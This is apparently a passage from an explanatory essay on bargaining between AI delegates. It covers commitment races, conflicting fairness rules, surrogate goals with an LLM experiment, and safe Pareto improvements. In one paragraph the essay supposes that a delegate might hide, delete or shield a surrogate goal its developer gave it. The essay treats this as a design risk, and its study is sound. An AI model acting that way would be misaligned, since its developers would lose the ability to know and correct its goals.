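A responder who accepts any positive offer will get tiny offers from a selfish proposer. A responder who rejects everything below 50 gives the proposer a reason to be fair, but gets nothing whenever the proposer is stubborn or has a different idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's responder accepts an unfair offer just rarely enough that it doesn't pay. If the fair share is 50 and the proposer offers 40, the proposer would keep 60. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects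 slightly less than 50. The same calculation works for other offers:

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | just under 5/6 | just under 50 | about 33 |
| 30 | 70 | just under 5/7 | just under 50 | about 21 |
| 10 | 90 | just under 5/9 | just under 50 | about 6 |

A proposer who knows about this rule gains nothing by making a greedy offer or by binding itself to one in advance. The rule applies to Chicken too. With the payoffs given earlier, a driver who faces someone bound to dare would swerve slightly less than ten times in eleven. The daring driver then averages just under 0, the payoff each driver gets when both swerve.

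The rule also limits the damage from honest disagreement about what is fair. If the proposer thinks it deserves 60 and the responder thinks an even split is fair, they still reach a deal about five times in six. If the responder thinks the proposer deserves only 40, they reach a deal about two times in three.

Others make the broader claim that sound reasoners never reward threats, so nobody has a reason to threaten them. On this view, if every superintelligent system reasons soundly, only agents that reason badly will race to commit. Yudkowsky takes a similar view of commitment races, although an agent following the probabilistic rule sometimes gives in.

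### When the other side has already committed

DiGiovanni answers that both proposals assume too much about the other side. The probabilistic rule works perfectly against a counterpart that knows the rule and chooses the best response to it. But a counterpart in a commitment race has a reason to commit before it knows whom it will meet.

Suppose A believes that 80% of the agents it might meet will concede to a claim of 90, while the other 20% follow Yudkowsky's rule. Binding itself to 90 is then worth about 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82, compared with the 50 it would get from a fair demand. If A meets an agent that follows the rule, they fight slightly more than four times in nine. A may regret the commitment once it learns which kind of agent it has met, but committing was a good bet given what A believed at the time.

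A policy of never giving in has the same weakness. In the earlier example, a system demands 20 and will otherwise destroy 50 of the target's value. A target that always gives in loses 20 to every threat, while one that always refuses loses 50 each time someone carries out a threat. Refusing is better on average only if it deters more than 60% of the threats. That depends on what the threateners believed when they committed, so the target can't ensure it by reasoning well.

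Even an agent smart enough to be dangerous may refuse to adapt to the fair policy. DiGiovanni points out that the fair agent itself refuses to adapt to its counterpart to avoid being easy to exploit, and the counterpart may refuse for the same reason. The fair policy fully solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it.

Highly capable agents may not converge on the same way of bargaining, because how well a bargaining method works depends on who else is bargaining. They often do converge when solving other problems, where some methods work better than others. An aggressive bargaining style may do well among agents that mostly give way but badly among agents that mostly don't. Two systems with different histories could therefore each learn the style that worked best for them, and the two styles could clash. Even two systems that accept the same theory of rational choice might model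 a dispute differently or give weight to different evidence about their opponent.

Another proposed solution is for agents to be *updateless*, which means acting on the plan they would have wanted to adopt before they learned certain facts. An updateless agent doesn't have to rush into commitments, because it can work out later what it should have committed to. This helps it avoid commitments that are foolish because it overlooked something. But if two updateless agents ignore each other's demands in order to protect their own bargaining power, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, and their initial beliefs may lead both to refuse to yield.

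Yudkowsky has also suggested a procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness. Suppose A and B each think they deserve 60 points. A first proposes 60 for itself and 40 for B, then 55 and 39, then 50 and 38, giving up five points for every point B loses. B does the same with the roles reversed. After five steps, the two paths meet at 35 points each. This wastes 30 points but is much better than getting nothing. If A had started by claiming 70, the paths would have crossed at 32.5 for A and 22.5 for B, leaving A 2.5 points worse off for its greedier claim.

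DiGiovanni objects that A might refuse to take part. Suppose A is confident that B would give in if a clash meant getting nothing. Under the procedure, a clash still leaves B with something, so B may demand more. B could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure, but A would then have to verify what B would have done in a situation that never arose. Safe Pareto improvements, which a later section covers, are meant to reduce the cost of clashes without giving either side this reason to refuse.

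These objections don't show that catastrophic conflict is likely. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid it in most cases, partly because more kinds of counterparts will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. DiGiovanni and Yudkowsky disagree about how confident anyone can be of this. An agent that has unusual values, or that would lose little in a fight, may think the gains from aggressive demands are worth the risk.

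### Fairness rules that disagree

So far we have mostly treated 50 as the fair share. But real disputes are often lopsided, and then different impartial rules can give different divisions. Suppose A and B dispute 100 units of computing power. A can use all 100 units, but B can use only 50, and each unit a side can use is worth one point to it.

The *Nash bargaining solution* picks the outcome with the highest product of the two sides' gains. Here that is 50 each, because 50 × 50 = 2,500 is more than any other division gives. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 100 and B at most 50, so each gets two thirds of its maximum, or 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B.

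If A considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fair and B prefers Nash's, their claims add up to 116.7. Each can defend its claim with a respectable principle and accuse the other of demanding too much. Kokotajlo uses these two solutions in the story of the AI systems that go to war over the definition of bullying.

Each rule has an advantage over the other. If B could use all 100 units, both rules would give each side 50. Limiting B to 50 units removes only divisions that neither rule had chosen, so Nash's solution stays the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves a sixth of the supply to A. A supporter of Nash can reasonably object that removing those divisions shouldn't change the outcome. However, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution never makes a party worse off when there is more to share, while Nash's sometimes does.

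Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare these two with the *utilitarian* rule, which maximises the total gain, and the *egalitarian* rule, which maximises the gain of whichever side gets less. Each of the four lacks at least one property that seems desirable. For example, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules require a common scale for measuring the two sides' gains, while the other two do not.

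They illustrate the disagreement with a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach, because the payoffs add up to 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, because the worse-off friend gets 2 instead of 1. Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss between the concerts, which gives the friends 3 and 1.5 on average, the highest product of payoffs. In the symmetric version from the first section, every impartial rule selects the coin toss.

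Impartial rules can still exclude extreme demands. If one concert gave the two people payoffs of 15 and 10, and the other gave them 1 and 11, the second would have a lower total, be more unequal and leave the worse-off person with less. Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial rule would choose it. But the two sides could fight over the reasonable demands that remain.

### Demands that nobody chose

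An AI system can learn to make demands that nobody chose. Suppose a developer trains a system on the demand game from the start of this section, against opponents 70% of whom claim 40. The system learns that claiming 60 earns more. A second developer independently does the same. When the two systems meet, both claim 60 and they clash, although each developer trained its system to do well and neither wanted an aggressive one.

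Torges notes that systems trained together could correct this because each clash would lower their scores. Some training environments might reward a system for always refusing unfair offers, since this protects it from exploitation. A system that imitates people could also copy their refusals, along with whatever standard of fairness those people had.

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested the effect of separate training. They used two learning methods designed to produce cooperation. One, called LOLA, accounts for how its own behaviour will affect what the other player learns. The other is a form of tit-for-tat that learns a cooperative strategy based on a chosen fairness rule and punishes departures from it. The researchers tested agents first with the partners they had trained with, then with agents from separate training runs.

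The agents played four repeated games. Two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate, and separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two, the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky and a lopsided version of the Coin Game, players can disagree about which way of cooperating is fair. In those games, performance fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same fairness rule and sharply when they followed different ones.

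LOLA had no fairness rule. In Bach or Stravinsky, some of its training runs settled on one concert and some on the other. Agents trained as a pair coordinated well with each other, but agents from different pairs often did not.

The lopsided Coin Game shows how a disagreement about fairness can look like cheating. Two players move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. Both must step on the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one player benefits from it more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the other coin. Players following the utilitarian rule always take the cooperation coin, but under a rule that also penalises inequality, the player who benefits less sometimes takes the coin of their own colour instead. A utilitarian tit-for-tat agent treats some of these moves as defection and punishes them.

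The researchers then built a more flexible agent that accepts a set of fairness rules. When it detects that its partner is following a different rule, it picks again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain this way. The following scores are from the lopsided Coin Game, where 0 means complete failure to cooperate and 1 means the best result under at least one of the rules:

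| One player accepts | Other player: utilitarian | Other player: inequality-averse | Other player: both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both rules** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two agents were each trying to be fair, but they scored 0.12, a near-total failure. When they swapped rules, they scored 0.92, probably because each then followed the rule that favoured its partner, so their claims no longer overlapped. Different fairness rules are therefore dangerous mainly when each side holds the rule that favours it. This is probably common, since people tend to find their own side's principles convincing.

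When one player was flexible, the result improved from a failure to a fairly good one, with a score of 0.69 or 0.91 depending on which player it was. But an agent that accepts both rules ends up following the inequality-averse rule whenever its partner accepts only that one. A developer who expects flexible opponents therefore has a reason to build a stubborn system.

Stastny and colleagues also show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. In the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky, suppose the first player insists on Bach and the second on Stravinsky. Neither can do better than to give in, so the first player can get at most 2 and the second at most 1. If the first player could earn more than 2 by insisting on Bach, going along with Stravinsky would not be an equilibrium. A policy that does better than this against many kinds of opponent has to give up something that a selfish opponent can take.

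The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI ability. The agents were small networks that knew each other's payoffs but couldn't talk to each other, and the researchers had written the flexible agent's fairness rules and switching method by hand. Current systems can discuss a disagreement in words, which might help them find a rule they both accept, but a system can still gain by being the one that refuses to switch.

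### Differing beliefs about the other side

Two systems that share a fairness rule can also clash if they start with different beliefs, or *priors*. In the earlier example, the threatener says it will destroy 50 unless the target pays 20. The target should pay if it puts the chance of the threatener following through above 0.4. Suppose the threatener has bound itself to follow through and expects any sensible target to put this chance at 0.9. The target puts it at 0.3, so it expects to lose only 15 by refusing, and it refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat.

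This looks like a problem of hidden information, and a verified copy of the threatener's code could solve it in this case. But the standard models of hidden information assume that each side knows what the other initially believes. Torges argues that nothing ensures this when systems are trained separately. Many different starting beliefs are reasonable, and which ones a system has could depend on the random initialisation of its network or on the opponents it faced in training.

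Experience may not correct them either. A system can learn how often cars stop at a junction from millions of examples, but it may never have seen a rival carry out a threat when war depends on it. Two very different beliefs about the rival can both fit all the evidence from ordinary dealings but lead to different predictions about whether it would carry out such a threat.

### What people do

Experiments with people offer some evidence on whether different upbringings lead to incompatible demands. Torges cites a study by Joseph Henrich and others of the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 25% to 57% of the money, compared with 42% to 48% among university students in Western countries. Hessel Oosterbeek and others separately analysed many studies and found that responders' behaviour varied by culture but proposers' did not.

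These figures suggest that people learn different standards from their surroundings, but they don't show that the standards would clash, because the proposers and responders in each experiment came from the same society. A low offer may be safe where responders accept low offers. A clash could arise if a proposer used to offering 25% meets a responder used to rejecting anything below 40%.

In most studies, players from different cultures cooperate less and compete more with each other than players from the same culture do. Torges considers this only weak evidence, because the players may simply have distrusted strangers. It is also unclear how well the comparison applies to AI. People share an evolutionary history that separately designed machines lack, but AI systems trained on similar human writing with similar methods may have more in common than people from distant societies do.

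Chlaß and Miettinen found more encouraging results when they let people make binding commitments. Two players divided 12 euros in an ultimatum game, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both players first committed simultaneously to a minimum share. If the two minimums added up to more than 12 euros, no deal was possible.

In theory, a selfish proposer gains nothing by committing in this game, and a selfish responder should then commit to taking 10 euros. In practice, proposers and responders both committed to roughly half. After several rounds, each with a new partner, almost every pair reached a deal. In the ordinary ultimatum game, which has no commitments, players still lost a noticeable amount of money to rejected offers in the late rounds. Being able to commit therefore helped these players waste less money, although Schelling's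 argument suggests a serious risk of deadlock.

This is good evidence that a clear and widely shared idea of fairness can prevent a clash. But the experiment made the fair split easy to find. A euro was worth the same to both players, half of 12 is a round number, and the players had several rounds to learn. When two AI systems divide computing power that one can use much better than the other, there is no equally obvious midpoint, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

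### Agreeing on a rule is also a bargain

Capable systems that foresee this problem could try to agree on a fairness rule before they discuss who gets what. Torges objects that any rule will favour one side, so choosing one is itself a bargaining problem. In the dispute over computing power, A gets 66.7 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 50 under Nash's, so A will argue for the first and B for the second. Torges describes the result as "incompatibility problems all the way down", because a rule for choosing between rules would favour one of them too.

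The regress shows that neither side can escape the conflict of interest just by moving to a more abstract question, but it doesn't rule out agreement. Suppose A proposes a lottery that picks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with probability 0.75, while B wants that probability to be 0.25. A would get 62.5 on average under its own proposal and 54.2 under B's. The gap is 8.3, half of the original 16.7. Each side would therefore lose less by giving in, while a fight would be as damaging as before, so both have more reason to settle. A rival that knows this can still refuse to give in.

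A regress also stops once both sides accept the same rule at any level. People often stop one with a convention such as tossing a coin or splitting the difference, without first proving that the convention is fair. Some researchers hope that advanced systems will reason together about which principles a good rule should satisfy and agree on an answer both find acceptable. Torges thinks this is possible but sees no guarantee that training will produce systems inclined to do it. A system might also be unable to do this if its developer, or an earlier version of it, has already committed it to a demand.

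Theory offers some support for convergence. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargainers who can back down from a demand if they accept a penalty. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, and when the penalty is very large, the model predicts one particular division, the Kalai solution (the egalitarian rule is the best-known example of this kind). In other equilibria, the parties reach a deal only after a delay. Two systems from rival developers that first meet in a crisis may lack the familiarity that makes agreement immediate.

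Developers may be in a better position than their systems to choose a rule, and the earlier they choose the better. Before the systems exist, developers don't know which of them a given rule will favour, so they have less reason to fight over it. Torges sees this as a reason for them to coordinate in advance instead of leaving the choice to their systems, which will be able to work out exactly what they would lose under each rule.

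## Surrogate goals that draw threats away from what people value

Even if developers coordinate early, some disputes may end with one side carrying out a threat. A *surrogate goal* could make that outcome harmless. It is an extra goal that a principal gives its delegate so that anyone trying to pressure the delegate will threaten something the principal doesn't care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

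In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who might face death threats. She changes her goals so that she also strongly wants to stop anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere unless she gives him money. If she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive. People can't easily change their goals like this, but developers could build such a goal into an AI system.

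### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. In the *default threat*, a rival tells a shop's AI delegate that it will spend $100 on negative advertising unless the shop leaves the local market. The shop has built its delegate to care just as much about the rival burning $100 of its own money, so the rival can make a *surrogate threat* to burn the money instead.

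Suppose that leaving the market would cost the shop $150 and bring the rival $150, and that the advertisements would cost the shop $400 in lost sales. The possible results, in dollars, are:

| What happens | Rival | Shop | How the delegate values it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate gives in** | +150 | −150 | −150 |
| **Delegate refuses, rival runs the advertisements** | −100 | −400 | −400 |
| **Delegate refuses, rival burns $100** | −100 | 0 | −400 |

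If the delegate gives in, the surrogate goal makes no difference. The shop still loses its market, and the rival may use what it gains to threaten others. The surrogate goal helps when the delegate refuses, perhaps because it doubts that the rival is serious. Suppose it refuses three times in ten and the rival always follows through. The rival then gains an average of 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = $75 with either threat. The shop loses an average of $225 when the rival threatens to advertise, but only $105 when it threatens to burn money.

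The rival loses nothing from this change, which is an advantage over a policy of never giving in. Baumann warns that threateners may punish a target that makes threats less profitable, to deter others from doing the same, and the punishment would harm what the target really values. The shop also doesn't have to judge how strong its bargaining position is, as it would if it offered the rival a fixed payment to leave it alone.

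### What would make the rival switch

The rival has a reason to switch only if burning money costs it no more than advertising, the delegate gives in to both threats equally often, and the rival believes that it does. With the numbers above, the rival is indifferent between the two threats, so it might still choose the advertisements. The shop could make the rival prefer threatening to burn money by making the delegate less willing to give in to threats of advertising. But if a careless rival overlooked the surrogate goal and threatened to advertise, the delegate would then refuse more often, and the shop would suffer more advertising campaigns.

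The shop could instead make the surrogate threat slightly less costly to carry out. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* has a definition that covers this case. A delegate's policy is *α-concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, the delegate is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. When α is just above 1, the policy is called *concession-equivalent*. The definition concerns only how the delegate responds to threats, so a developer could meet it without changing the delegate's goals more broadly.

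A cost ratio well above 1 can make up for a rival's small doubts about whether a surrogate goal is real, but not for greater distrust. Suppose the ratio, α, is 1.25, so that burning $80 has the same effect on the delegate as spending $100 on advertisements. If the rival fully trusts the surrogate goal, its average gain rises from $75 to $81. It will still switch from advertisements to burning money if it sees less than about a 4% chance that the goal is fake and the delegate would let the money burn. With a ratio of 2, this threshold rises to about 11%. If the rival puts the chance above 29%, it will stay with advertisements even if burning costs it next to nothing.

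Generosity also attracts threats. If preparing either kind of threat costs the rival $80, the rival would lose money on a threat worth $75 but profit from one worth $81. The shop would then lose $105 on average to a threat it would not otherwise have faced. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate goal that is as close as possible to *threatener-neutral*, meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive.

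### When the rival knows its own costs better

Neutrality is hard to achieve when only the rival knows what each threat would cost it. For example, negative advertising might damage its reputation, or burning money might make customers think it is unstable. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener that privately knows both costs and chooses the less costly threat.

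In his example, the two costs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the target decides how much cheaper the surrogate threat is on average. Making it cheaper deflects more threats but weakens the target's bargaining position. If the parties bargain according to Nash's solution and the threat is fully credible, the target's concession grows by half of whatever the threatener saves. The last column below assumes that the original threat would cost the target 10 and that there is a 30% chance of the threatener carrying it out:

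| Average discount on the surrogate threat | Chance the threatener chooses it | Average bargaining loss | Net gain for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | 1.44 |

Here a discount of about 2 works best, even though it leaves 8% of threats aimed at the original goal. If the target would lose only 1 from the original threat, every discount in the table does more harm than good. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful against catastrophic threats, where avoiding the harm is worth a somewhat worse deal.

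### Choosing the surrogate

A good surrogate goal shouldn't distract the delegate from its other work. Baumann's example is preventing platinum spheres of an odd size, which takes no effort because such spheres almost never exist. Another option is a goal that matters only when somebody makes a threat. A delegate with this kind of goal would ignore a bank fire but respond to a rival who threatened to burn money. The delegate would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult.

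The surrogate should also be separate from what the principal values. If it were "prevent murder", a death threat would target both goals at once. Even with separate goals, a threatener might add the original threat to the surrogate one to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate for which threats can grow without limit, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can make a larger sphere or burn more money. The cost of carrying out the surrogate threat should also change with the cost of the original threat. For instance, better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap to produce and so invite more threats.

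It is hard to prove that an agent has a surrogate goal that rarely affects its behaviour. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that observers often judge what an agent values by what it spends effort on. They can see a shop protecting its reputation every day, but they never see its delegate trying to stop people from burning money. To convince observers, the delegate could spend resources on this, but that would be wasteful. The methods described in earlier sections for inspecting an AI system's code or goals would help more.

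A principal could also pretend to have added the goal, but a rival that saw through this would threaten the original goal. If the goal is genuine but the rival thinks it is fake, the rival still threatens to advertise, and the delegate responds as it would have if the shop had never added the goal.

Baumann also describes a more ambitious version, in which the delegate tries to prevent something its principal would welcome. The shop's delegate might be as averse to the rival giving $100 to the shop owner's favourite charity as it is to the advertisements. If the delegate then refused a threat and the rival carried it out, the charity would receive the money. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle.

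### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which people then checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a place in its business directory. The default threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also has a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

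The models' normal behaviour made testing difficult. Some seemed inclined to refuse every threat, which would have made the task trivial because they would already have treated threats against the surrogate goal like any others. Models also often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, then tried four ways of adding the surrogate goal.

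The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals, told the model to adopt one, and gave labelled examples of different threats. For the second method, fine-tuning, they trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats in the way it had answered the matching default threats. They trained it on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. The third method used a short program to call the model three times:

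1. The model decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the matching default threat. "I'll burn $100" becomes "I'll spend $100 on negative advertising".
3. In a fresh conversation, the model responds to the rewritten message.

The fresh conversation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the real threat is only to burn money. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model must respond to both kinds of threat the same way. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

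To measure success, the researchers sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario. They compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the default threat, and averaged the squared difference over all scenarios. They then subtracted an estimate of the noise, because chance alone can make identical behaviour look different. For example, if a model gives in half the time to both threats, two sets of 20 samples will have a squared difference of 0.025 on average, which looks like a gap of 16 percentage points. A remaining squared difference of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about 3 points.

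They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 950 of them the burning would be an accident, and in 266 somebody plans it, often as performance art. A delegate with a well-designed surrogate goal should act in these cases as it did before. The results were:

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and default threats | Change in behaviour when there is no threat |
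|---|---|---|
| **Prompt, no written reasoning** | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10 points |
| **Prompt, with written reasoning** | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5 points |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9 points |
| **Three steps, with or without fine-tuned rewriting** | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed responses to default threats or scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt did alter responses to default threats. It also made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some of the tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, though GPT-4's scores did not fall much. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects, but it worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that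 only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

The paper appeared in April 2026, but its experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were long out of date by then. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 two years earlier. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes in recognising and rewriting threats. But no rival took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether a threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real or choose to target it.

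A small difference in how the delegate responds to the two threats could also matter more than it seems. In the shop example, suppose the delegate gives in to threats of burning money 67% of the time, compared with 70% for advertising. The rival will then stay with advertising unless it can get the 67% response by burning no more than about $77. With a gap of only three percentage points, advertising must therefore cost the rival about 1.3 times as much as burning money before it will switch.

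### Disputes that don't fit the simple case

In the experiment, a model could only give in or refuse, but a real shop might also answer negative advertisements with positive ones. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the matching response would be when the rival threatens to burn money, since there is no damage to repair. They suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, instead of matching every response.

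Some threats have no harmless equivalent because the threatener partly wants to carry them out. If the advertisements would win the rival $60 worth of new customers, their net cost is $40, so the rival won't burn $100 instead. The shop could still offer a surrogate that costs the rival $40. If the advertisements would bring in more than $100, the rival would want to run them anyway, so a surrogate goal can't deflect them.

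A surrogate goal may also fail to deflect threats that affect third parties. A death threat puts pressure on the victim's whole family, while a threat to make a platinum sphere affects only the person who cares about it, so an extortionist may prefer the death threat. The family could all adopt the same surrogate goal, but then each member might have to pay to stop threats meant for another. Baumann proposes that everyone use a common scheme that gives similar surrogates to people with similar goals. This would be hard to organise, and each person might gain by choosing a rarer surrogate that attracts fewer threats.

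### The temptation to be tougher

Once the rival switches to burning money, refusing costs the shop nothing while giving in still costs it $150, so the owner would like the delegate to refuse every time. But if the delegate refused only surrogate threats, the rival would go back to advertising. If the delegate refused every threat, the shop would lose $400 whenever a rival had already bound itself to advertise.

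The owner can make its delegate less willing to give in to threats without explicitly ordering it to. A company that expects to be safe from threats might train a more stubborn delegate or choose a more aggressive negotiating style years before any dispute. Competition could have the same effect without anybody intending it, if companies keep whichever delegates lose them the least money. A rival that suspects any of this has a reason to ignore the surrogate goal.

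The delegate may also want to undo the arrangement. Since it now wants to prevent money from being burned, it has a reason to hide this goal, delete it, or protect it with a second surrogate goal. Yudkowsky rejected surrogate goals because the changed agent would want to change itself again. Baumann thinks a developer could prevent this by making the delegate want to keep its current goals. An updateless agent might not need a new goal, because it could follow a policy of taking surrogate threats seriously.

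Setting the surrogate goal before deciding how tough to be can reduce the principal's temptation to be tougher. A principal who makes that decision first, knowing that a surrogate goal will follow, has little to lose from a refused threat. DiGiovanni's agenda suggests setting the goal first, so that a delegate that treats burned money as a real loss decides what to demand and when to give in. It may also be enough for the rival to check that the delegate has this goal and full control of the negotiation. What else a rival would need to verify is an open question in the broader theory of safe Pareto improvements, which the next section covers.

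## Agreements that soften conflict without settling who gets what

A surrogate goal lets one side reduce the harm it suffers when it refuses a threat. Two sides can also agree to make clashes less damaging for both without settling who gets what. Suppose the companies in the earlier lawsuit agree to draw lots if their demands clash, using the odds they would face in court. Each can still demand whatever it likes, and the agreement has no effect if the demands are compatible. If they clash, each company can expect 10 more than it would from a lawsuit, because neither pays legal costs.

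This agreement is a *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022 in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Let *p* be a profile of strategies, one for each party, and let *f* be a rule that turns any profile into another. In the version of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if every party *i* gets at least as much from *f*(*p*) as from *p*, whatever *p* is:

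*u*<sub>i</sub>(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) for every party *i* and every profile *p*

For at least one profile, some party must also do strictly better. The improvement is "safe" because it doesn't depend on which strategies the parties would have used. DiGiovanni mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. Like the lottery, single combat works only if the loser honours the result.

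An ordinary compromise is harder to agree on than a safe Pareto improvement. Two players of Chicken could toss a coin to decide who dares, but a player who expects to dare while the other swerves would see the coin toss as a loss. If both players expect to win, no compromise looks good to both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that players have a reason to hide what they expect, since admitting that they would probably swerve invites the other to dare. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require anyone to say what they expect or consider fair, because the change helps whoever turns out to be right.

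But by making a clash less damaging, the lottery gives both companies a reason to demand more. The definition compares *f*(*p*) with *p* for the same *p*, but the companies can choose a different *p* once they know that *f* will follow.

### Chicken with Concede

One solution is to improve every outcome in proportion, so that each side has the same reasons for choosing as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which player 2, who picks the column, can also concede:

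| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so Swerve *strictly dominates* Concede and player 2 should never concede. Unfortunately, conceding produces the highest total payoff, 8.

The players can use that total by agreeing to play a *token game*. Each privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect of their own, but the players have bound themselves to do the following in the real game:

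| Player 1 writes | Player 2 writes | What they do in the real game | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | Dare | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| **Dare** | Swerve | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| **Swerve** | Dare | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Swerve** | Swerve | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |

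Each payoff *v* in the original game has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays at 5. No player does worse in any cell than in the same cell of the original game.

The token game halves every difference between a player's payoffs, so it doesn't change whether daring or swerving is better. In both games, a player should dare if the other dares with a probability below 1/6. In the equilibrium where both dare with probability 1/6, each player averages 3.83 in the token game, compared with 2.67 in the original.

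The players can't just remove the crash. If both got 4 when both wrote "dare", each would do better by writing "dare" whatever the other wrote, and they would always end up with 4 each. A player who expected 5 would reject that compromise. Since the payoffs can't add up to more than 8, the best payoff they can arrange for a crash is −2, if both players' payoffs change by the same formula. The agreement therefore leaves a real chance of a crash so that it doesn't affect the bargaining.

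### Two assumptions about how games are played

The argument rests on two assumptions, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) state in general form in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*. First, players never use strictly dominated actions, so removing these actions doesn't change how they play. Second, players treat two games alike if the games are *isomorphic*, meaning that each player's payoffs in one are a positive multiple of their payoffs in the other, plus a constant.

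Both assumptions are weaker than a prediction of what the players will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the problem of predicting which equilibrium players will choose "unsolved and probably unsolvable". Their assumptions avoid this problem by linking the outcome of one game to the outcome of another. If the players would have crashed in Chicken, they both write "dare" in the token game, and if player 1 would have won Chicken, player 1 also wins the token game.

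The assumption that dominated actions can be ignored is doubtful for delegates that can read each other's code. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other. Anyone who ruled out cooperation because it is dominated would predict the wrong result. The assumption is more reliable when each delegate chooses its action separately.

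The assumption about isomorphic games holds for an ideal maximiser of expected utility, whose choices don't change when its payoffs are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Real delegates may respond to other differences. A system with a rule of thumb such as "avoid disasters" might swerve when a crash would lose it 9 but dare when it would lose only 2. If both players dared half the time in the token game, each would average 2.5, less than the 2.67 from the original equilibrium.

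### Burning money, making payments and selling bets

In earlier work on token games, players could commit only to actions in the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add three further abilities.

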